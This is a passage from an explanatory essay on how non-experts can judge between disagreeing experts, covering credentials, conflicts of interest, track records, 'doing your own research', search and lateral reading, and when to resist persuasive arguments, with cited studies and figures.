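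Finally, the credential has to be in the right subject. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge questions outside their field. Trespassing can be hard to recognize. The philosopher Johnny Brennan regards the physicist William Happer, who denies that humans cause climate change, as a trespasser, but Levy notes that climate science uses a lot of physics.

### Interests and biases

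An expert's financial interests are often easier to discover than their competence. If two engineers disagree about whether a house is sinking, and the one who says it is also sells underpinning, the homeowner has a reason to prefer the other's opinion. A financial interest can distort even an honest engineer's judgment.

Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with non-profit sponsors, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may pay mainly for analyses of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a company-sponsored analysis that favours the drug is weak evidence, while one that criticizes it is unusually credible, like the flat-Earth advocates' reports of the midnight sun.

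An interest shared by a whole field is harder to spot. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for grants might all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and consulting more of them would not reveal it. Climate sceptics accuse climatologists of this, and climatologists do need grants and enjoy prestige. Levy thinks the two sides' incentives are in fact very different, but doubts that a layperson could establish this.

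Sponsors can also mislead people by funding genuine research. The tobacco industry paid for studies of rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Even when the researchers were honest and their findings correct, the research as a whole drew attention away from cigarettes.

### Track records and the eclipse

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources, but judging them seems to require already knowing the right answers. His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the Sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see.

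An astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly must have some knowledge or method that other people lack, and an observer can discover this without learning any astronomy. A single success can be strong evidence if a guess would almost never have been right. Suppose a town will have exactly one visible eclipse in a certain year. A guesser has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the day, while a competent astronomer is practically certain to get it right, so a correct prediction gives a likelihood ratio of about 365 in favour of competence. Eight correct yes-or-no predictions in a row would give a ratio of only 256 (2⁸). After one correct eclipse prediction, an observer who had thought that only 1 in 100 such forecasters was genuine should be about 79 per cent confident in this one.

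A layperson can judge experts by their repairs as well as their predictions. A car owner who can't diagnose a fault can still see whether the engine runs again. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves this way can train others and vouch for them, so a layperson can place some trust in people whose own records are unknown.

A forecaster can fake a good record simply by hiding the failures. A swindler could tell 512 people that a share will rise next week and another 512 that it will fall, then write again only to those who received the correct prediction, splitting them in half the same way each week. After ten weeks, one person will have seen ten correct predictions in a row.

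Many honest experts have no track record that a layperson can use. Grundmann notes that historians and mathematicians rarely make predictions, and that many scientific predictions come true only inside laboratories. Even a mechanic's track record is partly hidden. Levy observes that if new brake pads work well, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

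In public controversies, experts may disagree about what happened in the past. During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists accused epidemiologists of overlooking the indirect harm that lockdowns did to health. Past recessions should offer some guidance. Levy cites one estimate that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and another that it led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthier countries, but also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists can't agree on how many people died, a layperson can't use the death toll to judge their earlier advice.

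Even perfect records can mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a community of researchers who try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round and can see how accurate everyone's past predictions have been. In one version they rely only on their own tosses, and in the other they also move their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records.

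Listening to the best performers made the community less accurate on average. In the early rounds some researchers had good records by luck, and their mistakes spread. Once everyone held similar opinions, they made similar predictions, so their records no longer showed clearly who was most accurate. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone, but only a little when half of them chose their sources at random.

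The researchers in Huang's model share their conclusions but never the results of their tosses. Real scientists can correct a lucky colleague by looking at the data, at least when the colleague has shared it. Another model, by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, gives a more hopeful result, partly because its researchers learn slowly whom to trust. Huang's result is therefore a reason to be wary of short records and early fame, but not to ignore a weather forecaster's ten years of published forecasts.

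### Anderson's criteria and the climate

Anderson combines several of these sources into a checklist for citizens. It has to be usable by someone with a high-school education and web access.

| What to judge | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Training in the field, then published research in it, then recognition by others who work in it |
| Honesty | No funding from interested parties, faked data, selective statistics or misquoted opponents |
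| Responsibility to other researchers | Submits to peer review, shares data, answers rebuttals, does not promote well-known crackpot theories |
| Consensus | Reviews of the literature, surveys of qualified experts, statements by scientific academies |

Anderson ranks expertise on an eight-step scale from laypeople to leaders of the field, and says the weight given to a speaker should rise most steeply once they publish research in the field. A doctorate in another science counts for little on a technical question. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

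Anderson tested the checklist on human-caused climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. One survey had found that 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to it. In a review of the research literature, 75 per cent of papers supported the view that humans were causing warming or took it for granted, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it.

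The other side could point to the Oregon Petition, whose organizers claimed 31,072 signatures as of 2008. Only 3,697 signatories claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and about 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the signatories who claimed such doctorates and found one active climate researcher. Six said they would not sign again. Some signatories may also have relied on a report sent with the petition that imitated the layout of a leading scientific journal and included a false volume number.

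Climate change is a favourable case because the expert consensus is unusually large and well documented. On a question about diet or back pain, a layperson may find no surveys of experts. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* disputes Anderson's view that such assessment is easy, and argues that experts should carry more of the burden when they address laypeople.

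The American public also moved away from the scientific consensus on global warming, even though the evidence was easy to find online. In Gallup polls, the share who said that most scientists believed global warming was occurring fell from 65 per cent in 2006 to 50 per cent in 2010. Anderson argues that citizens can judge experts but often have little inclination to do so, because of misleading news coverage, limited contact with people who disagree, and a tendency to trust experts who share their values.

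### Whether to abandon the problem

Levy thinks that people on both sides already use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's. A climate sceptic may check an expert's credentials, funding and supporters as conscientiously as anyone else, but trusts different institutions for the answers. People can therefore use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones. This helps those who already trust the right sources, but can lead everyone else further astray.

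Levy supports this by going through the five sources and arguing that using them properly in a lasting dispute takes expertise. Only someone who knows the field can tell whether its members rely on each other too much or whether a grant has distorted a result. A layperson who tries is acting like an epistemic trespasser, with even less training. If we should distrust a physicist's verdict on vaccines, we should also distrust a layperson's verdict on which vaccine researcher is right.

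Levy concludes that philosophers should stop looking for rules that laypeople can use to choose between experts, and that society should instead make the signs of reliability more accurate, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach. He compares this to what happened when towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller. Governments, trade associations and stock exchanges then developed other ways to guarantee quality and credit.

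The best reply is that some facts about experts are exoteric, meaning that outsiders can check them, even when the experts' subject is not. A layperson who doesn't understand the atmosphere can still learn that few of the Oregon Petition's signatories claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, or notice that a speaker has ignored a rebuttal. Such facts don't settle the dispute, but they can be evidence, with a likelihood ratio above 1. Levy shows that each sign is fallible and that a determined opponent can imitate it. But the signs would be worthless only if imitation made them equally common on both sides, and the Oregon Petition fell well short of that.

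Track records also give people who don't already trust experts a reason to start. Someone who distrusts every university can still watch an eclipse begin on the day astronomers predicted, and can then reasonably trust astronomers and, to a lesser degree, the institutions that trained them. To extend this trust to fields without visible predictions, Grundmann advises laypeople to treat members of the scientific community as minimally competent and to accept what most of them agree on, unless they learn that the community has stopped working properly, as Soviet genetics did under Trofim Lysenko.

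This reply has limits. Success in predicting eclipses is little evidence of expertise in the economics of lockdowns, and Grundmann's advice won't persuade someone who believes that the scientific community is corrupt. Disputes that people can settle by pointing to a clear record or an obvious fraud also tend to disappear, leaving those in which the signs of whom to trust are weakest. When competent and honest specialists are divided, the layperson should often stay undecided, as Anderson recommends.

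Levy's proposal doesn't avoid the problem either. Somebody has to decide which news sources are reliable enough to deserve a wider reach, and the public has to judge whether to trust that decision.

### How well laypeople choose

*Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) reports that nobody has yet produced a systematic empirical account of how laypeople choose between experts. It draws instead on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of how people evaluate messages in general. People give more weight to a source that has good access to the information, has been right before, has an incentive to take care or has the majority on its side. Most of these cues resemble Goldman's. But people also consider whether a message fits what they already believe, while Goldman's ideal layperson has no opinions on the subject that they would rely on.

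An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, which Anderson describes, shows how much people's values can affect whom they accept as an expert. Participants saw photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author said that global warming posed a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values considered the author a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent.

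Some adjustment of this kind is reasonable. A person with good grounds for believing that the Earth is round should think less of a geographer who denies it. But few participants could have had such grounds for their views on climate risk. If they judged the authors only by their conclusions, they made the same mistake as the livestream viewers who dismissed the Antarctic witnesses.

Laypeople's sense of what is plausible contains some information. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge 27 prominent findings. Their predictions were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. If they were equally good at spotting successes and failures, these figures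 correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.4 and 2. That is a modest improvement on guessing in a field where about half of published findings replicate. The advantage probably doesn't carry over to physics, because people have no everyday experience of electrons to match their experience of human behaviour.

People also respond to expert agreement when they hear about it, but news coverage can hide it. Anderson cites an analysis in which nearly 60 per cent of *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles on climate change suggested doubt about its existence or causes, compared with 9 per cent of newspaper articles in New Zealand and Finland. Journalists who quote one expert from each side may make readers think that experts are evenly split.

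In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message moved people's estimates of the consensus closer to the true figure by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to take a typical participant past about 68 per cent of those who had not seen it. Belief in climate change itself rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would take the same participant past 52 to 54 per cent. The message did not directly increase support for public action, and adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

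The messages worked better on people who had underestimated the consensus, including those on the political right or with little trust in climate scientists. On Levy's account, people who distrust a group of experts should get little from hearing that its members agree. These participants did revise their estimates of what scientists think, but their own beliefs about the climate changed much less.

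## Looking things up instead of testing them

People who don't want to take a scientist's word for something often say they will do their own research. Most people mean reading by this, rather than experimenting. For its February 2026 report *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News*, Pew Research Center asked 3,560 American adults what they usually think of when they hear that someone is "doing their own research". The most common answer was comparing information from different sources (84 per cent), followed by looking at scientific studies (77 per cent) and using a search engine (72 per cent). About seven in ten thought of questioning what news organizations or officials say, and 63 per cent thought of looking for firsthand experiences or personal stories.

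Nothing on Pew's list was a direct test. A parent who doubts a dentist's advice on fluoride and reads three websites is relying on the testimony of three strangers instead of the dentist's. The parent may be better informed as a result, but only if the strangers know more than the dentist or mention something the dentist left out.

In the same survey, 82 per cent of adults said they at least sometimes check news stories by doing their own research, and Republicans and Democrats did so about equally often. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that Americans have far more confidence in their own ability to check the news than in other people's, although people can't on average be better at it than others.

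### A command, a signal and a method

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and two psychologists looked for the origin of the slogan, and the earliest user they found was Milton William Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who said that President Kennedy's driver had shot him with a weapon built by aliens. Cooper told followers to "believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". By contrast, the fringe author Immanuel Velikovsky, whose 1950 bestseller claimed that other planets had nearly hit the Earth, discouraged readers from looking into the claim themselves.

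*Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) distinguishes several uses of the slogan. It can be a command to think independently, or a signal that the speaker values autonomy and evidence, and perhaps dislikes elites. In an argument, it lets a speaker spread a claim without having to defend it, as in "Some people think vaccines cause cancer, so do your own research." Finally, it can stand for a method of forming beliefs, in which people answer a question for themselves instead of accepting the experts' answer.

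For some supporters, the slogan "do your own research" may be more of a signal than a method. Chinn and Hasell (2023) surveyed 1,421 Americans in December 2020 and 975 of them again the following March, for *Support for “doing your own research” is associated with COVID-19 misperceptions*. People who liked the idea of doing their own research trusted scientific institutions less and held more false beliefs about COVID-19. Both differences grew over the three months, even after accounting for the kinds of news people followed. Sedona Chinn says in Barncard (2023), *During pandemic, proponents of ‘doing your own research’ believed more COVID misinformation*, that later work has found little connection between supporting the slogan and actually seeking information.

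The survey cannot show that the slogan misled anyone. Chinn told The Badger Herald that the results are associations, and distrust of scientists could easily have come first. The link with distrust also comes partly from how the questions were worded. One of the three statements that measured support for the slogan was "I prefer to do my own research rather than rely on experts and intellectuals", and someone who distrusts scientists will tend to agree with that whatever they read.

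The slogan "do your own research" isn't always a sign of conspiracy thinking. In *What does it mean to “do your own research”?*, Chinn, Hasell and Shao (2026) analysed Facebook and Instagram posts about reproductive health, food and vaccines. The posts sometimes warned of suspected conspiracies, but more often encouraged people to become well informed and decide for themselves.

### When the method helps and when it harms

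Taken literally, doing your own research is impossible because, as Hardwig argued, every researcher depends on other people's work. Ballantyne and his co-authors compare it to driving your own car on your own highway. In a looser sense, doing your own research means gathering and weighing evidence yourself, and how well people do that depends on the question.

Ballantyne and colleagues set two conditions for looking things up competently. The person's method of gathering and judging evidence must give the right answer often enough, and the person must not ignore a reason to distrust it. Suppose someone sees drops on a window and concludes that it is raining. This method is fine if a neighbour's sprinkler wets the glass for a few seconds a week, but unreliable if the sprinkler runs for hours every day. In the second case, anyone who knows about the sprinkler and still relies on the window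 is being careless.

By this standard, most people can competently look up a train time or compare the running costs of two fridges. They know what a good source looks like, and they soon find out if they were wrong. The method does most harm when a question is easy to understand but hard to answer. For example, some amateur mathematicians look for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that no such method exists. Anyone can understand the task, but following the proof takes some advanced algebra. A few amateurs have spent decades trying to persuade mathematicians that Wantzel was wrong, and more research only took them further from the truth.

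Beginners also tend to stop searching too early when the first evidence all points the same way. If one coin lands heads in all five tosses and another in three of five, most people are readier to draw a conclusion about the first, but the tosses hardly distinguish the two coins. Even if the coins are identical, the two tails will both come from the same coin 44 per cent of the time. With 15 tosses of each coin and the same proportions, there would be six tails, and all six would come from one coin less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who watches five videos against a vaccine and stops there has a sample as small as the five heads, and a biased one, because the video site selected clips by how likely this viewer was to watch them.

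A little experience can raise confidence faster than skill. In a 2018 study by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, participants diagnosed patients from symptoms that were informative but not conclusive. They started cautiously, but after a few cases they were much more confident than their accuracy justified.

### Searching for news that is false

Social media companies, charities and government agencies advise people to look up stories that seem suspicious. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments in the United States. They picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, and in most experiments participants saw them within three days of publication. Each article counted either as true or as false or misleading, depending on the most common verdict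 among the professional fact-checkers who rated it.

The table shows how much searching changed the share of ratings that called an article true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some people searched, others did not | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. As in 2, but at least three months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
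| 4. As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. As in 1, with searches recorded by a browser extension | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, searching raised the share of people who believed a false article from about 30 to 36 per cent. In the second, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly rated it true changed theirs to false.

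Poor search results probably explain much of this. Reliable outlets often ignore a false story, at least at first, so a search may bring up mostly low-quality sites. Researchers call this a *data void*. In the fifth experiment, 38 per cent of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15 per cent of those who searched about a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got poor results, but not among those whose results were all very reliable. The two groups had typed different things and may have differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

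The results depended heavily on the search words. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77 per cent of the searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned unreliable results 63 per cent of the time, and searches for "famine" without it never did. Low-quality sites also reuse each other's stories, so a reader who finds the same story on five of them may have found only one source.

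Searching had the benefit of also raising belief in true articles, especially those from low-quality sites (by 23 points in the fifth experiment). But in the first experiment it raised belief in true and false articles by similar amounts, so it was of little use for telling them apart.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The fact-checkers often disagreed, and when Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles with a clear verdict, the effect pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Their data are from 2019 to 2021, and search engines have changed since. A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite. Its 104 participants rated misleading videos less credible after searching, and the average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic can't explain the difference, because Aslett's fourth experiment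 was also about COVID-19. A more likely reason is that people found better information about the videos than about the articles.

### Feeling informed

Searching can also change how much people think they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, had some participants look up explanations online. In nine experiments, searching led people to overrate the knowledge in their own heads, even about questions unrelated to the ones they had looked up. This result held when the researchers controlled for the time people spent and the content they saw. In one experiment, the searchers also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions.

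Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who had searched the internet for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who had only read the same explanations, so the extra confidence did not come from extra information. The effect resembles the illusion of explanatory depth.

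Easy texts have a similar effect. Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues gave 73 German adults real articles on medical questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Some came from specialist publications and others from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) reports that after reading the popular articles, participants agreed more with the claims, were more confident that they understood the issue and felt less need to consult an expert.

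The popular and specialist articles differed in more than difficulty, so Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, wrote easy and difficult versions of the same texts by translating or keeping the technical terms. The readers were 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. When a text agreed with this belief, their wish to consult an expert averaged 3.88 on a seven-point scale after the easy version and 4.86 after the difficult one. When a text attributed climate change to the Sun or the Earth's orbit, ease made no significant difference. Easy writing seems to make people less inclined to consult an expert mostly when they already agree with the conclusion.

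This is partly reasonable, since a reader who can follow an argument has more basis for judging it than one who can't understand the jargon. But replacing the jargon doesn't make the climate any simpler, and a reader of the easy version still can't tell what it leaves out.

In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of studies. People who saw plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them than people who saw technical versions. Some participants first watched a video made to counter this bias, but it made no difference.

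### Lateral reading

Sam Wineburg, who studies how people judge information, told Education Week (2021) that professional fact-checkers usually glance at an unfamiliar site, leave it, and open new tabs to find out who is behind it. They go back to the site only if it checks out. Wineburg calls this *lateral reading*. Schools, by contrast, usually teach pupils to read a text thoroughly before judging it.

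Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians, 10 fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* describes one task, in which participants compared information about bullying from two organizations. These were the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples.

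The fact-checkers recognized the difference, but many of the historians did not. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many historians judged the sites by superficial features such as fonts and footnotes, and several concluded that the smaller group was more reputable. Their professional habits may have misled them. A footnote is a fairly good sign of reliability in a scholarly journal, because reviewers and rival scholars may check it, but it may mean nothing on an unfamiliar website.

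The study was small, and Stanford University (2017) reports that the researchers chose people they expected to be good at the task. Fact-checkers also do this work every day and may have known more about the organizations. Comparing the groups therefore cannot show whether the technique would help other people.

Classroom trials are a better test of that. Wineburg and his colleagues tested lessons in lateral reading in high-school government classes across a school district and published the results in 2022. Ballantyne and his co-authors cite this work as evidence that training can reliably improve people's skills. It is less clear how long the improvements last.

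*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (2025) found that lessons on misinformation, taught within ordinary subjects such as history, psychology and art, had no long-term effect on how reliable students thought true and false news stories were. This gives some reason for caution, although the lessons may not have taught lateral reading.

Lateral reading has a good chance of working because it replaces a question laypeople can't answer with one they often can. A parent can't easily tell whether a website's claims about bullying are correct, since that depends on research the parent can't assess. But anyone can find out who runs the organization behind it, how large it is and why its founders set it up. In Goldman's terms, these facts are exoteric. By contrast, someone who pastes a headline into a search engine is checking whether other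 sites repeat the story, and sites can copy a false story.

Lateral reading still requires trusting somebody, because what other people say about a website is also testimony. Levy's objection applies here too. A reader who thinks that all major newspapers lie will take their criticism of a website as a recommendation. The technique is most useful to people who already trust some reliable sources and have come across an unfamiliar site.

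### What personal inquiry is good for

Chinn, whose survey linked the slogan to false beliefs, still calls it "objectively good to do your own research". She told Barncard that people who seek more information about their health conditions have better treatment outcomes. This is also a correlation, and patients who read a lot may be better off in other ways, but there are good reasons to expect that the reading itself helps somewhat.

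Looking up an explanation can give a reader understanding. Someone who accepts that wings produce lift because an engineer said so can't do much with the belief, but a person who has read Babinsky's explanation can work out why a paper aeroplane flies and notice some mistakes in what other people say about wings.

Reading can also show whether a question is settled. In an hour at a library, a layperson may learn that specialists disagree about a diet, or that they stopped disagreeing decades ago. This won't enable the layperson to judge the evidence, but it is often enough to decide whether to defer to the specialists or stay undecided.

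Finally, people know things about their own lives that experts don't, and have more reason to check. A doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing that the patient takes another one bought over the counter. A patient who sees a warning about that combination in the leaflet can ask a pharmacist before taking either. The patient doesn't need to understand the chemistry or decide that the doctor is incompetent. Ballantyne and his co-authors call this approach *humble inquiry*, in which people ask whether they are competent to answer a question and, if they aren't, find someone who is.

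## Resisting persuasive arguments that one cannot check

People who look things up will sooner or later come across someone who argues better than they do. Each step of the argument seems to follow and the reader can't find a mistake, but nearly all specialists reject the conclusion. A layperson looks stubborn if they refuse to change their mind, but if they always give in, they will believe whichever good debater they heard last.

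In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends refusing to be persuaded by arguments in a field where one knows one can't tell good arguments from bad. His term for this refusal adapts "learned helplessness," which psychologists use when a person or animal stops trying because earlier efforts made no difference.

### Velikovsky and his rivals

When Alexander was young, he read Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites the history of the ancient Near East, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals then made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. After several more rounds he was no closer to an answer.

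Reading other fringe authors helped Alexander. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have overwhelming evidence. But one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a meteor strike or a lost Ice Age civilization. These theories contradicted each other, so at least some of the arguments that had seemed practically proven were wrong. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology say.

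If someone now offers Alexander a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from what historians believe, he will agree that it makes sense but keep his old opinion. He does this only with notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He thinks doctors are right to do something similar when they ignore an exciting new study until others have repeated and reviewed it.

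### What being convinced is worth

Alexander says his policy follows from the rules of probability. Suppose a reader gives a fringe theory a 1 per cent chance before hearing the case for it, and its skilled advocates would convince the reader 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who finds the case convincing should raise the odds from 1:99 to 1.5:99, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. If the advocates would succeed equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 1 per cent.

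An argument that fails to convince is more informative here than one that convinces. It would fail 10 per cent of the time if the theory were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false, so a failure lowers the reader's probability that the theory is true from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

People rarely know how often false arguments would convince them, but Alexander could estimate it from his reading. If five theories exclude each other, at least four are false, so a reader convinced by all five has been fooled at least four times. Someone who could see through half of all such arguments would be fooled by all four only one time in sixteen. The next book of this kind is therefore probably at most twice as likely to convince the reader if it is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. Finding it convincing should raise a 1 per cent belief to 2 per cent at most.

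This reasoning does not support everything Alexander says. He says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person was right, but a reader who should stay at 1 per cent still accepts one chance in a hundred, which could matter if the theory concerned a poison in the water supply. The calculation also doesn't explain where the 1 per cent comes from. Alexander got it from the professors, though he had found their arguments no more convincing than the other side's. His policy is therefore only as good as his way of choosing whom to trust. It also leaves open how far an argument that a reader can judge should outweigh an expert's word.

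### The costs of not listening

With the same figures, someone who heard the case for 100 strange theories, one of them true, and believed every one they found convincing would accept about 59 false theories and have a 90 per cent chance of accepting the true one. Someone who refused to listen would avoid these mistakes. Refusing is better unless the benefit of accepting the true theory is more than about 66 times the harm of accepting a false one.

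Occasionally a persuasive argument against accepted opinion is right. Alexander says that people who never learn to resist such arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he admits that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A society in which everybody deferred would never correct its authorities. But it needs only a few people who don't defer, and they will do better if they learn the subject first.

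The refusal also protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander thinks most people defend themselves by rejecting any claim that sounds "weird", and he points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Someone who grew up among astrologers and followed this rule would keep believing in astrology.

The habit can also spread to subjects a person can judge. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, concluded that doctors were killing new mothers by examining them with unwashed hands. Deaths on the ward fell sharply after the doctors began to disinfect their hands, but many doctors still rejected his conclusion. Patients had some excuse for deferring to these doctors, though the doctors themselves could have looked at the number of deaths.

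Alexander has since argued for engaging with fringe claims, and he has written at length about whether the drug ivermectin cures COVID-19. Some readers objected that taking such a claim seriously makes people more willing to believe the next one. He replied that published studies, doctors and American senators already supported this claim, so ignoring it would not make it go away. Several early studies had looked impressive until other researchers found them flawed or fraudulent, and the drug didn't work in better studies.

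Alexander also thinks that people who believe only idiots fall for conspiracy theories will be unprepared for one that sounds sensible to them. Dishonest people can also exploit a simple rule of trusting experts. His example is a newspaper article that implied most economists opposed school vouchers by saying that only 36 per cent supported them. In fact 19 per cent were opposed, and the rest were unsure or hadn't answered. He still advises trusting experts over one's own judgment as a first approximation. This is compatible with his earlier essay, because a person can study false arguments to learn how convincing they are without letting the arguments change their mind.

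### How gullible people are

Alexander thinks that politicians and swindlers could argue most people into anything if those people listened. The psychologists Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) have a higher opinion of people's defences. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, they propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call *epistemic vigilance*, for checking what others tell them and who is telling them.

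Sperber and colleagues begin with the different interests of speakers and listeners. A listener wants to learn something true and relevant, while a speaker wants to produce an effect, which a falsehood sometimes does better. If listeners had no way to protect themselves, listening would often harm them, and they would do better to stop. But people rely on communication all the time, so they must adjust their trust well enough to benefit from listening on average. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also loosely watch where everyone is going, and watch more closely when somebody looks drunk or aggressive.

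Hugo Mercier, one of the psychologists who proposed this, rejects the idea that humans began gullible and slowly became warier. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says that a chimpanzee will generally ignore a person who points to where something is, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust each other. Humans accept far more information than other apes do, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check it.

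An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show that people first believe what they read and need extra effort to reject it. Participants read statements about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". The experimenters sometimes distracted them while they were taking in that word, and participants later tended to remember the false statements from those trials as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In a 2005 study, Uri Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

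People judge some signs of a speaker's competence and honesty better than others. They decide very quickly whether a face looks trustworthy. In one study, participants who saw a photograph for a tenth of a second gave much the same ratings as people with unlimited time (the correlation was 0.73). But people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when they are trained and even when the liar is three years old. A speaker's past accuracy and motives are better guides.

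Listeners can also check the message itself by asking whether it fits with what they know and whether the argument holds up. This check did not work for Alexander when he read Velikovsky. His policy amounts to giving it up in one field and judging only the source.

The evolutionary argument shows at most that listening to others was beneficial on average, for the kinds of things our ancestors talked about. Someone who believed a lie about where to find food would go hungry, but a false belief about the date of an ancient flood has no such consequence, so neither evolution nor experience prepares people to detect it. Mercier accepts that the checks work less well on remote questions such as the shape of the Earth, where intuitions can mislead people.

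### Rejecting truths and accepting falsehoods

Even on such questions, Mercier argues, people more often reject something true than accept something false. His main example is vaccination, which he says a few per cent of people in every society firmly oppose and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent are hesitant about. Opponents' reasons differ from place to place. They have said that vaccines cause autism or sterility or, in the case of the smallpox vaccine, turn people into cows. Mercier infers that these stories are not the main cause of the opposition. He thinks many people feel it is wrong to inject a healthy baby with something related to a disease, and then pick up whatever justification is available locally.

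A parent who rejects the truth that a vaccine is safe also accepts the falsehood that it is dangerous, so this example can count as either kind of error. To compare the two kinds, researchers need a fixed set of true and false statements.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles on experiments of this kind, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 1 (completely accurate), false items averaged 0.36 and true ones 0.60, so the averages were 0.36 and 0.40 away from the ideal ratings.

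People were about equally good at telling true stories from false ones whether or not the stories suited their politics. But they were more sceptical of stories that favoured the other side, and showed no clear scepticism towards those that favoured their own.

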